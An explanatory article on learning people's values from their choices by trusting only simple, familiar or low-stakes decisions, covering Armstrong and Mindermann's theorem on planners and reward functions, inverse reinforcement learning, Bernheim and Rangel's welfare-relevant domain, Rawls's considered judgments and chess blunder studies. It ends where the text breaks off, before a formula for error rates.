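# Trusting human choices only in simple, familiar or low-stakes situations

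## Why choices alone do not reveal what a person values

Trusting human choices only in simple, familiar or low-stakes situations is a proposed way to find out what people value. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and computer scientists write programs that infer a driver's goals from recordings of driving. But people make mistakes, and to an observer a mistake can look exactly like a preference. The proposal is to take choices at face value only where people plausibly choose well by their own standards, learn their values from those choices, and apply those values to harder cases, such as retirement saving or public policy, where their choices are a poorer guide. Welfare economists have developed versions of this idea under the name "welfare-relevant domain", and it also appears in research on making AI systems act on human values.

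### Three choices with two readings each

Anna, an office worker, buys a large cheese sandwich at noon, takes the same underground route to work every morning, and has never joined her employer's pension plan. The obvious interpretation is that she likes cheese sandwiches, prefers that route, and would rather have money now than in old age, but each choice could also be interpreted as a mistake.

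If Anna had ordered her sandwich at ten in the morning, she might have picked something lighter. In one of the field experiments in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?*, lunches that people ordered ahead had about 100 fewer calories (roughly 10%) than lunches they ordered to eat at once. That difference does not show which order reflects what people value, because the noon order may be a lapse, or the morning order may be the wishful thinking of someone who is not yet hungry.

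Even a familiar choice like Anna's route to work, which she has had hundreds of mornings to get right, may be a mistake. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of London's 270 underground stations for at least part of its length, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed 6,946 people who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week after it ended, the share who had switched to a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike than among the rest. (Other ways of defining the affected group gave 1.2 to 2.8 points.) The researchers conclude that many commuters had never found their best route. This conclusion assumes that the journey people chose after the strike reflects their preference and that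 their earlier one was an error.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, cite figures from four companies that changed the enrolment rules for their retirement plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% to 96% were in it. Hardly anyone's wishes for retirement can depend on which option is the default, so under at least one of the two rules many employees ended up with an outcome they had not really chosen. A low savings rate is also hard to interpret. Beshears and colleagues point out that it could come from a person who cares little about the future and correctly foresees large medical bills, or from one who cares a great deal about the future and underestimates those bills.

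### The planner and the reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, expressed this ambiguity mathematically. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, represents what the person values by giving a score to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, haste, bias and confusion. Formally, p maps a reward function to a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

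An observer wants R and can see only π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by supposing that π is already known in full, so that the observer can predict everything Anna will ever do. Their first theorem is that this knowledge places no restriction at all on her values:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. If Anna had such a planner, she would choose the cheese sandwich and leave the pension form blank no matter what she wanted, so she might want anything, including to go hungry.

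The practical cost of this ignorance appears in terms of regret, which is the value a person loses, by a given reward function, compared with the best available course of action. Suppose an assistant has to act on Anna's behalf and follows some policy π of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied learning from corrupted rewards:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

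Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. The assistant cannot rule out that reward function by watching Anna, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

This alone need not be alarming, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. More surprisingly, the paper argues that a preference for simplicity does not rule out a planner that ignores a person's values, even though such a planner looks contrived.

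Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. This length depends on the programming language, so they assume a reasonable one, in which basic operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers take little code. They then build three pairs, which they call degenerate, directly out of the policy:

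- The indifferent planner with an empty reward function, (p_π, 0). Anna values nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- The greedy planner with a made-to-measure reward function, (p_g, R_π). The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate score. The function R_π gives a score of 1 to whatever Anna in fact does and 0 to everything else. On this account she is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do what she does.
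- The same pair with both signs changed, (−p_g, −R_π). Anna always takes the action with the lowest score, and the action she takes is the one with the lowest score.

All three pairs reproduce Anna's behaviour exactly, and all are short. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function produces that policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length for any compatible pair. A search for the shortest explanation would therefore tend to select one of them, even though none is useful to someone who wants to help Anna.

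We can construct another pair without inventing strange values. Suppose (p, R) is a sensible account of Anna, accurate about both her tastes and her biases. Define the reversed planner −p as doing with any reward function what p would do with its negative: −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair (−p, −R) fits everything she does equally well, and its description is only a couple of minus signs longer. According to this pair, she detests cheese sandwiches and dreads a convenient journey, and she is as bad at getting what she wants as she is good at it in the sensible account.

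The claim that simplicity fails is only partly proved. Given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are provably close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is much longer, and they support this informally. They point to anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number shifts how much people will pay for something. In one well-known experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and each kind of good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. None of the degenerate pairs contains this information. Human judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and within one person from one occasion to the next, so much of any sensible pair looks like a matter of choice.

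A sceptic can fairly reply that human behaviour is itself complicated, so an account of it can be complicated without being more complicated than necessary. The shortest program that generates the behaviour might contain something recognisable as Anna's values. Nobody has settled whether it does, and the reply addresses only the degenerate pairs. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, the reversed pair would be practically as short, and it would give Anna exactly the opposite values.

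Changing the measure of simplicity has not helped much either. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the result still holds for the indifferent planner, and for the other two degenerate pairs under one extra assumption about how planners read their input. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to allow other degenerate pairs that split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires.

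### Why watching people in more situations does not help

Computer scientists have known a milder form of this problem since the beginnings of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The usual version assumes that the person behaves optimally and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. Typically there are many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the reasons into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability occurs when reward functions differ only in their units. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so it doesn't matter which set is the true one. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when the observed behaviour doesn't provide enough evidence. If Anna's usual line is both the fastest and the emptiest,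 her choosing it doesn't show whether she cares about time or about getting a seat.

Observing a person in new environments closes the second gap. If Anna were in a city where the fast line is the crowded one, her choice would distinguish between the two hypotheses. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely design environments can recover the reward function as fully as theory allows, and that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

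Later work has extended this to people who choose with some randomness. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who sees behaviour in a single environment can recover a reward function only up to a potential, which is roughly a bonus that a person collects on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a 2022 proof that rewards learned from sufficiently varied environments can carry over to new environments, even where some of this ambiguity remains.

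All these results assume that the observer knows how the person's values lead to action. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, and without it, observing the person in new environments no longer helps. The policy π already specifies what the person does in every situation, including the fast crowded line, so any pair compatible with π is compatible with the person's behavior in all of them.

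*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal essay on the same argument, gives a toy example. A simple machine presses button 0 repeatedly. If someone else presses a switch, X, the machine changes to button 1, and another press of X changes it back. An observer who has read this program has nothing more to learn about the machine, but its behaviour still fits three interpretations. The machine might want button 0, with X forcing it to act against its wishes. It might want button 1, with X setting it free. Or X might change what it wants. In human terms, X might be coercive brain surgery in the first case, release from a tiresome social duty in the second, and a change in what gives pleasure in the third. No further test of the machine could decide among these interpretations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every test.

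Some recent methods tolerate small human mistakes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and the learned reward is then wrong by about the same amount. This works because the method requires that a reward function close to the true one explain the person's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still returns a well-defined reward function when the assumed model of choice is entirely wrong. That function may not be the person's own, and nothing in the result shows the error.

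### Normative assumptions

What the observer lacks is a view about planners, and behaviour cannot supply it. Probability theory puts the point compactly. How strongly Anna's behaviour supports a hypothesis R about her values is given by

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p.

The last factor is the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed. Without it, the left-hand side cannot be calculated. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that supply this probability normative assumptions. These are assumptions about values or rationality that an observer needs to infer values from behaviour but cannot get from observation. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

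The most widely used normative assumption is that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, in proportion to an exponential of their value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The parameter β sets how rare mistakes are. If one sandwich is better than another by one unit, Anna picks between them at random when β = 0, takes the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1, and does so about 95% of the time when β = 3. Choices alone do not reveal β and the reward function separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. Changing the sign of both also leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is the reversed pair again, and researchers exclude it by requiring β to be positive. Robot designers still use the model in 2026. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks people to demonstrate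 a task again while attending to particular features, and the designers decide in advance to trust the behaviour related to those features more by assigning them a high β and the others a low one.

Noise of this kind falls evenly around the best option, whereas many human errors lean the same way every time. Owain Evans and colleagues showed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that changing the assumptions about errors can reverse the preference inferred from the same choices. In one of their examples, a simulated person eats out three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that assumes only random errors would, other things being equal, infer that the person prefers the donuts. Their model also allows for people who give too much weight to immediate pleasure, and it puts the probability that this person prefers the café at 0.59,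 slightly better than even.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* surveys other assumptions researchers have proposed to fill the gap, including committing to a specific model of human error, studying how the brain produces decisions, and supposing that what people say about their values mostly agrees with what they do. It also explains why remaining uncertain about someone's values does not solve the problem. Once a machine has taken in all the evidence it will ever get, it averages over the remaining reward functions and maximises the average, which is again a single function with the same problem.

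People judge each other's mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. If the theorem holds for people as it does for machines, people must share some normative assumptions, and these evidently work well enough for everyday life.

### Narrow domains and the proposal

A poker example in the appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper suggests what one of those shared assumptions might be. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her choice is consistent with both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice anyone could tell which was right by watching what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards,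 but that this already takes many normative assumptions for granted. The main one is that Alice is unlikely to make a mistake when she can see all the cards, because the choice is then so simple.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, made a similar observation about machines in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Despite the name, Christiano considers it wide open. A more accurate model of the person does not solve it, because even a perfect model would only let a machine imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, the machine needs an account of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard.

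He makes an exception for sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave approximately rationally, a simple model of error is approximately right, and inferring their goals works. He doubts that the method would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where the consequences of a decision affect everything else. He leaves open the possibility that inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains could be a building block for something larger, though he expects that to require new ideas.

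Economists make the same kind of exception. Beshears and colleagues doubt that many financial decisions reveal what people prefer, but they accept that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla prefers chocolate.

Assuming that people choose near-rationally in even a small domain rules out one of the three degenerate pairs the theorem allows, the reversed pair. Someone who nearly always gets the best available result by R gets nearly the worst by −R, so she cannot count as near-rational by −R. The other two pairs still pass the test with no regret, because a person with no values has nothing to lose and a person whose only goal is to do what she does never fails. To exclude them, an observer must also assume that people's values concern things that recur in other situations, such as time, money, taste or health. If someone only valued buying one particular sandwich at one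 particular counter, an observer could not use that to predict what she wants from a pension.

The proposal therefore requires more than people choosing well in some situations. Its argument is as follows.

1. There are situations, together called the trusted domain, in which people choose near-rationally: the options they take are best, or almost best, by their own values.
2. An observer can recognise these situations without already knowing what the person values.
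3. The values that explain a person's choices in the trusted domain are also that person's values in hard cases, the situations outside it.

An observer can learn a person's values from their choices in simple, familiar or low-stakes situations, and can use those values to judge what would be best for that person in hard cases, even when the person would choose something else.

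## What it means to trust only some of a person's choices

Suppose Anna, like many employees, goes along with whatever pension rule her company adopts. She stays out of the plan if she has to sign up, and stays in if the company enrols her automatically. An adviser who trusts both choices can't tell from them whether she should save. One who trusts only the first would conclude that she is better off outside the plan, and one who trusts only the second would conclude the opposite.

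In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel worked out what follows from trusting only some of a person's choices. They define the set of trusted choices exactly and examine four grounds for leaving a choice out of it.

### Options and frames

Bernheim and Rangel define a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, given the information available to her. The frame, d, which they call an "ancillary condition", is a feature of the setting that may change what she picks but is not part of what she gets. A frame can be the time of the decision, the default option or a number that someone mentions just beforehand. Anna has the same two options under both pension rules, in or out, and only the frame differs.

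The observer partly decides what counts as the option and what counts as the frame. Someone could describe Anna's options as "in the plan after signing up" and "in the plan after automatic enrolment". Her two choices would then not conflict, because she would never have faced the same options twice. But if every detail of a situation counts as part of the option, each option occurs in only one situation, and no choice is a guide to any other.

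Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a feature belongs to the option or the frame by imagining that an adviser makes the decision on the person's behalf. If the feature stays the same, it belongs to the option. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by Anna at noon" is no longer true if the adviser chooses, so the time of choosing belongs to the frame. The hour at which Anna orders her sandwich is therefore part of the frame, but how hungry she is when she eats it is part of the option, because hunger affects the experience of eating. Analysts who draw the line elsewhere can still use the framework, and can see which disagreements about Anna's welfare come from where they drew it.

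### Comparing options within the trusted domain

G\* is the set of all choice situations under study. For each situation (X, d), C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to pick. An adviser selects a subset G of G\* and takes guidance only from the choices in G. Bernheim and Rangel call G the welfare-relevant domain, and it is the trusted domain in the first premise of the proposal.

They then define a relation, P\*, between options:

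x P\* y if, in every situation in G where x and y are both available, the person never picks y.

The relation x P\* y means that x is "unambiguously chosen over" y. The person need not pick x each time, since she may prefer some third option to both. If she picks y over x in one trusted situation and x over y in another, P\* does not rank them, and the adviser has to do without a ranking of the two.

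If Anna picks x from a set of options in a trusted situation, P\* ranks nothing else in that set above x. Bernheim and Rangel proved that any other relation with this property makes fewer comparisons than P\*. Because P\* never overrules a trusted choice, people's mistakes can be corrected only through the choice of G. An adviser who thinks Anna would be better off with something she turned down has to leave that decision out of G and give a reason.

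P\* also has no cycles if two assumptions hold. First, for every finite set of options, G contains at least one situation in which the person chooses from exactly that set. Second, she always chooses something. Suppose that a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a, and that she faces a situation in G with exactly these three options. She can't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. So she chooses nothing, which contradicts the second assumption.

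### Why a smaller domain settles more

A comparison under P\* must hold in every situation in G, so removing situations from G cannot destroy it. Removing situations can, however, create new comparisons by removing the choices that prevented them. When G includes both pension rules, P\* does not rank Anna's options. If the sign-up rule is removed, P\* ranks being in the plan above being out. If automatic enrolment is removed instead, the ranking is reversed. At most one of these two rankings can be right.

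Asking Anna herself which of her choices to trust does not settle the question. Suppose she can have £100 on payday or £110 a month later. Months in advance she picks the £110, but when payday comes she takes the £100. If the adviser asks her beforehand which decision should count, she answers at the same distance in time at which she favoured the £110, so her answer is hardly impartial. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just one more choice situation. Adding it to G can only leave P\* with the same comparisons or fewer. Letting it override the others requires a reason to rank it higher, and looking for that reason in a further choice leads to an endless series of choices about choices, and the different levels may not even agree.

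Bernheim and Rangel's first assumption means that G contains a trusted version of every choice, but this proposal may not supply one. Their adviser might discard the pension decision Anna makes with a confusing form and keep the one she makes with a clear form. Someone who trusts only simple, familiar or low-stakes choices may trust her choices of lunch and journey but no pension decision in any frame. P\* then gives no useful ranking of pensions. If no trusted situation offers both of two options, she trivially never picks either over the other, so each would rank above the other.

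This is why the proposal needs a reward function and its third premise, that the values which explain the easy choices also apply to the hard ones. Bernheim and Rangel don't need a reward function because they treat choices themselves as a guide and take no position on whether people have underlying objectives. They come closest to filling a gap this large when they consider people nearly all of whose choices are suspect, such as people with dementia. In those cases, they suggest using the choices of a similar person whose decision-making is intact.

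### Four grounds for leaving a choice out

American visitors to Britain are often hurt or killed because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers from this that they like looking left or want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel use the example to introduce faulty information processing, the ground for disregarding a choice that they defend most firmly. The person has the options in X but believes she is choosing from a different set, Y. The visitor wrongly believes that crossing an empty road is one of the options.

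People can misunderstand their options because they overlook something, forget it, forecast badly or learn too slowly from experience, and evidence other than choices can show that this has happened. Suppose a man picks x when he hears the options described, and y when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark when he had to read, most people would trust his choice of x. A simple test of knowledge can also show that someone has misunderstood the options. In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used neuroscience to argue that repeated use of a drug damages the brain's ability to predict rewards in the presence of cues associated with the drug, so an adviser should rely on choices that the user makes away from those cues. Where hard evidence is missing, they would mark a choice as provisionally suspect and let critics check whether including it changes the conclusions.

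In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), a later revision of the framework, Bernheim explains how this avoids circular reasoning. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim instead defines a mistake by reference to what the person believes about her options. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, which she prefers to apples, and takes it. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking inside both. Her false belief alone does not make it one, because she may also prefer pears to apples. An observer can establish all this without a prior theory of Norma's tastes.

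The requirement that a person would choose differently under better conditions also limits what a theorist can claim about her preferences. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that Norman, who never orders salad, actually prefers it but avoids it out of habit. If Norman wouldn't order the salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist.

This ground for excluding choices has limits, some of which Bernheim and Rangel state themselves. An adviser can seldom work out what Y was, so they usually have to discard the suspect choice rather than reinterpret it. The choices that remain may still conflict. The ground also covers only misunderstandings. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who would rather she preferred pears has no evidence that she is making a mistake. Likewise, if Anna understands both pension forms perfectly and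 still accepts whichever default she is given, both of her choices stay in the domain.

A second possible ground is coherence. If most of a person's choices fit together, an adviser might ignore the few that do not. Bernheim and Rangel apply this to people like Anna on payday, using a model in which a person gives everything later than the present an extra discount. With a discount of 20%, the £110 is worth £88 to her on payday, less than the £100 in her hand. Months earlier, she discounts both sums, to £88 and £80, and prefers to wait. Such a person may plan a lifetime's spending in one binding decision or settle it step by step. Some economists would discard the step-by-step decisions because they mix several points of view, while the single decision reflects only one. Bernheim and Rangel proved that, if those decisions are discarded, the best plan for an ordinary budget is the one the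 person would commit to at the start.

Much of that result follows from the fact that only a decision at the start can compare plans that differ from the start, since nobody can choose past spending. The result is therefore weaker evidence for foresight than it seems. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge a more basic defect in using coherence as a criterion. Any choice is coherent by itself, so the criterion depends on how widely the adviser looks for agreement among choices, and they have no general rule for how widely to look.

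Simplicity is the criterion closest to the proposal. Bernheim and Rangel write that there could be merit in trusting one-off choices between two options if people handle information better when choices are straightforward. Bernheim later gave the example of voters, who tend to favour candidates near the top of a ballot. He suggested that this bias might disappear with very short lists, or with two names placed diagonally on a screen. Bernheim and Rangel also describe a shopper, loosely based on a well-known experiment, who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but takes nothing when there are thirty. An adviser who trusts both decisions has equal grounds for recommending strawberry or nothing, while one who trusts only the decision at the small display would recommend strawberry.

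Their objection is that pairwise choices can go round in a circle. They give this example:

| Options available | The person picks |
|---|---|
| a and b | a |
| b and c | b |
| a and c | c |
| a, b and c | a |

With all four choices in the domain, a ranks above b and b above c. The options a and c are unranked, because the person picks c from the pair and a from the three. The best choice is a if she has to have one of the three. If we discard the three-way choice as too complicated, the smaller domain yields more comparisons, as always, and the new one is that c ranks above a. The ranking is now a cycle, so whatever the adviser recommends, something else ranks above it. No reward function fits either, since it would need R(a) > R(b) > R(c) > R(a). Either this person makes a mistake in at least one very simple choice, or she hardly cares which of the three she gets.

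The fourth ground, preponderance, means following what a person usually does and ignoring the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that anyone can say what "usually" means. An observer can define as many frames as they like, so counting situations gives no fixed answer. Anna prefers the £110 at every moment before payday and the £100 at only one moment, so counting moments favours the £110. Counting how often she faces each kind of decision, which Bernheim and Rangel call "an index of familiarity", might favour the £100, since people make many decisions about money with the money in front of them.

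They add that a person may choose best in a rare situation. For example, someone may understand a set of options only when a form presents them in one unusual way. The two days of the London underground strike may have been such a situation for some commuters.

Simplicity and familiarity, two of the proposal's three marks of a trustworthy choice, are on Bernheim and Rangel's list, where familiarity appears as one version of preponderance. Bernheim and Rangel consider both marks doubtful. The list does not include the third mark, low stakes.

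### Rawls's considered judgments

Moral philosophers have long used the same kind of filter. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1951) wanted to find principles for settling conflicts between people's interests. He proposed collecting the verdicts that competent judges reach under favourable conditions, finding principles that would yield the same verdicts, and applying those principles to cases that people find difficult.

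Under his conditions, the judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The conflict must be real, and preferably a fairly easy one that is likely to come up in ordinary life, so that people have had occasion to think about it. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts, heard all sides and come to feel certain, and other competent judges must agree about similar cases. The verdict must not come from deliberately applying a principle, because it could not then fairly test that principle.

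"Simple, familiar and low-stakes" fairly summarizes part of Rawls's list of conditions, but his conditions on stakes apply to the judge and not to the parties, who may have a great deal to lose. He also requires careful inquiry, which few people undertake before making small everyday choices.

Rawls also tries to avoid circularity. He defines competent judges by their intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and sympathy, not by the verdicts they give or the principles they hold. If he had chosen judges who already accepted certain principles, their agreement with those principles would not have been evidence for them. The proposal's second premise, that an observer can recognise trusted situations without already knowing the person's values, has the same purpose.

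Rawls and the proposal treat hard cases differently. Rawls tests a principle by applying it to a troublesome question, such as punishment, and seeing whether nearly all competent judges find the result acceptable after discussion. The proposal as it stands has no such check, because it does not take the person's own reaction to a hard case at face value. Rawls also allows a principle to overturn some of the judgments it came from. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have changed, and many withdraw the blame once someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, nothing could overturn a choice in this way once it is in the trusted domain.

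Rawls described considered judgments more briefly in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, they are judgments people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly, and Rawls would set aside any made hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that hesitation about a judgment is a reason to expect that reflection will overturn it, but not a reason to exclude it at the start. Carl Knight worries that excluding hesitant judgments can make distortion worse. A person with far-right commitments may feel some pull towards equality without much confidence in it, and excluding hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. The same could happen with choices. If Anna hesitates over the pension form every year before putting it away, her hesitation may be the best sign that she cares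 about her old age, but a domain of confident everyday purchases would not include it.

### One easy choice and one hard one

A small example shows what an observer gains by trusting the easy case. Anna passes two counters that sell the same sandwich at different prices, and she buys the cheaper one. Call the cheaper sandwich x and the dearer one y. Later she has to choose between two pension funds that hold the same shares, x′ with low fees and y′ with high fees, and she picks y′. Suppose that in each situation she either maximises her values or, through some error, minimises them. Four patterns of values then fit what she did:

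| At the counter (easy) | With the funds (hard) | What she values more |
|---|---|---|
| maximises | maximises | x over y, and y′ over x′ |
| maximises | minimises | x over y, and x′ over y′ |
| minimises | maximises | y over x, and y′ over x′ |
| minimises | minimises | y over x, and x′ over y′ |

Trusting the easy case eliminates the last two rows. In both remaining rows, Anna wants the sandwich she chose. In one she also wants the expensive fund, perhaps because she likes the company's name, and in the other she chose it by mistake. Watching her buy more sandwiches does not show which is true. With n easy choices and m hard ones, there are 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ patterns. Trusting all the easy choices leaves 2ᵐ of them, one for every possible combination of values for the hard cases.

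To rule out more rows, the observer has to connect the two situations, for example by assuming that Anna prefers to pay less in both or more in both. This assumption alone leaves the second and third rows. If the observer also trusts her choice in the easy case, only the second row remains, in which Anna prefers to pay less and has chosen the wrong fund.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar situation in a model of manipulation. A person acts rationally on a reward function R until a machine interferes with her, for example by propaganda or drugs. From then on she does whatever would maximise a different function, Rᵃ. Three accounts fit her behaviour, even if everyone agrees that she was rational beforehand. She may have stayed rational while her values changed from R to Rᵃ. The interference may have changed her values and destroyed her rationality, but by coincidence left her doing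 exactly what her new values required. Or she may have valued R all along, and the interference made her act against it. Her behaviour rules out only that she stayed rational and kept the same values, because then the interference would have changed nothing. Anna's two choices likewise rule out only one combination, that she always prefers to pay less for the same thing and chose well both times.

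### What low regret leaves open

We learn less from even the easy case than the table suggests, because the table assumes that Anna prefers one sandwich to the other. Trusting a choice means assuming that it has low regret. This rules out the reversed pair, but it doesn't rule out a reward of zero or a reward for whatever she does.

Neither reward helps in the hard case. If the reward is always zero, it doesn't matter which fund she holds or whether she eats. A reward for whatever she does makes the expensive fund right because she chose it, so an adviser could never find anything to correct.

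The first remedy is to state rationality as a property of the planner, and to require it for many possible values at once. Let D be the trusted domain and Reg_D the regret from choices in D alone. A planner p is near-rational in D if

Reg_D(p(R), R) ≤ ε for every R in a wide range of reward functions,

where ε is some small amount. This is a claim about what Anna would have done if she had wanted other things. Had she wanted to pay more for her lunch, for instance, she would have gone to the other counter. The indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function, fails the test because it would send her to the cheaper counter even then.

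A contrived planner can still satisfy this assumption. One such planner chooses perfectly whenever Anna's options differ in value, and makes her do what she actually does whenever they are equal. It has no regret for any reward function, and it fits her behaviour with a reward of zero. To exclude it, the observer must also assume something about how people behave when they don't care. The noisily rational model does this, since it implies that someone who values two options equally picks between them at random. Under a reward of zero, the probability that Anna goes to the cheaper counter twenty days in a row is then 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

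A reward function that rewards Anna for whatever she does has still not been ruled out, because a perfectly rational planner with that reward function would behave as she does. Ruling it out requires restricting reward functions to those that score outcomes, meaning what the person ends up with, and give an outcome the same score wherever it occurs. Under the two pension rules, a reward for whatever Anna does favours being out of the plan in one case and in it in the other. A reward function over outcomes has one score for "in" and one for "out", so either one of her two choices was a mistake or she does not care which outcome she gets.

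This restriction reflects the line between options and frames, and Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows how much depends on it. Suppose a person's well-being from choosing x out of a set X is

u = f(x) − α · [highest g available in X − g(x)].

Here f(x) is how much she enjoys x, and g(x) is how virtuous it is. The bracket measures her guilt at not taking the most virtuous option available, and α is how much the guilt hurts. If α is very large, she always takes the most virtuous option, so the bracket is always zero and her well-being is f(x). Her choices are perfectly consistent and she has no regret, but f has no influence on what she chooses. An observer who watched her order every lunch could learn g in full and still learn nothing about f. An adviser arranging a lunch for her would need to know f, because she would feel no guilt over a choice she did not make.

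Scoring only outcomes rules out this possibility by assumption. This is a drawback because temptation and guilt are real, and Bernheim thinks they affect how well off people are. His 2016 paper nevertheless recommends assuming that people care about the circumstances of choosing only as far as they affect what is chosen, since otherwise people's choices cannot guide anyone who has to choose for them. He adds that finding out which things people do care about probably requires asking them to some extent. He considers this safer than asking people how happy they are, because they only have to report whether something matters to them, not how much.

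## Are people more rational in simple choices?

For the proposal's first premise to hold, people must choose near-rationally in some situations, and simple choices are the natural candidate. In the poker example, Alice's choice seems trustworthy once she can see Bob's cards because it is then so simple. But "simple" has several meanings, and a choice can be simple in one sense and hard in another.

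### What makes a choice simple

Often "simple" means that there are few options, but finding the cheapest of forty bottles of water can be easier than deciding whether to join a pension scheme. It can also mean that the options differ in few respects. Someone deciding how many envelopes to stuff at 20p each is only choosing a number, but she has to weigh money against boredom and may have no idea where to stop. A choice may be simple because it takes little calculation, though deciding whether to move abroad for a partner also takes little calculation and can be very hard. One option may be obviously better, as when someone can take £10 or one of many smaller amounts. Or the consequences may be few and immediate, as they are when someone chooses a sandwich. A chess player may also have only a few moves to choose from, but her choice can lose her the game forty moves later.

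In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea borrows a definition from computer science that covers most of these meanings. A problem's complexity is the effort it takes to carry out the procedure that solves it properly. Researchers can't observe that effort directly, so they estimate it by counting the ways of going wrong, asking people how sure they are, or setting a similar problem with a known answer and recording the mistakes.

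### Chess endgames

Checking whether people make fewer mistakes in simple choices is hard when nobody knows which choice was right. In chess endgames, the right moves are known. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces, and the resulting tables list who wins, or whether the game is a draw, if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these tables to grade 24.6 million moves from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. It counted a move as a blunder if it gave away a win or a draw that the player could have forced.

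The researchers' basic measure of a position's difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. They trained a program to predict whether an amateur had blundered, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time given the players' ratings, 53% given the time left on the clock, and 75% given the difficulty of the position. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not help. The basic measure of difficulty alone gave 73%.

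Skill still matters when everyone faces the same position. For 25 positions that came up very often, predictions of who would blunder were 62% accurate using only the players' ratings. But differences in difficulty can outweigh large differences in skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

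A simple formula roughly fits the error rates:

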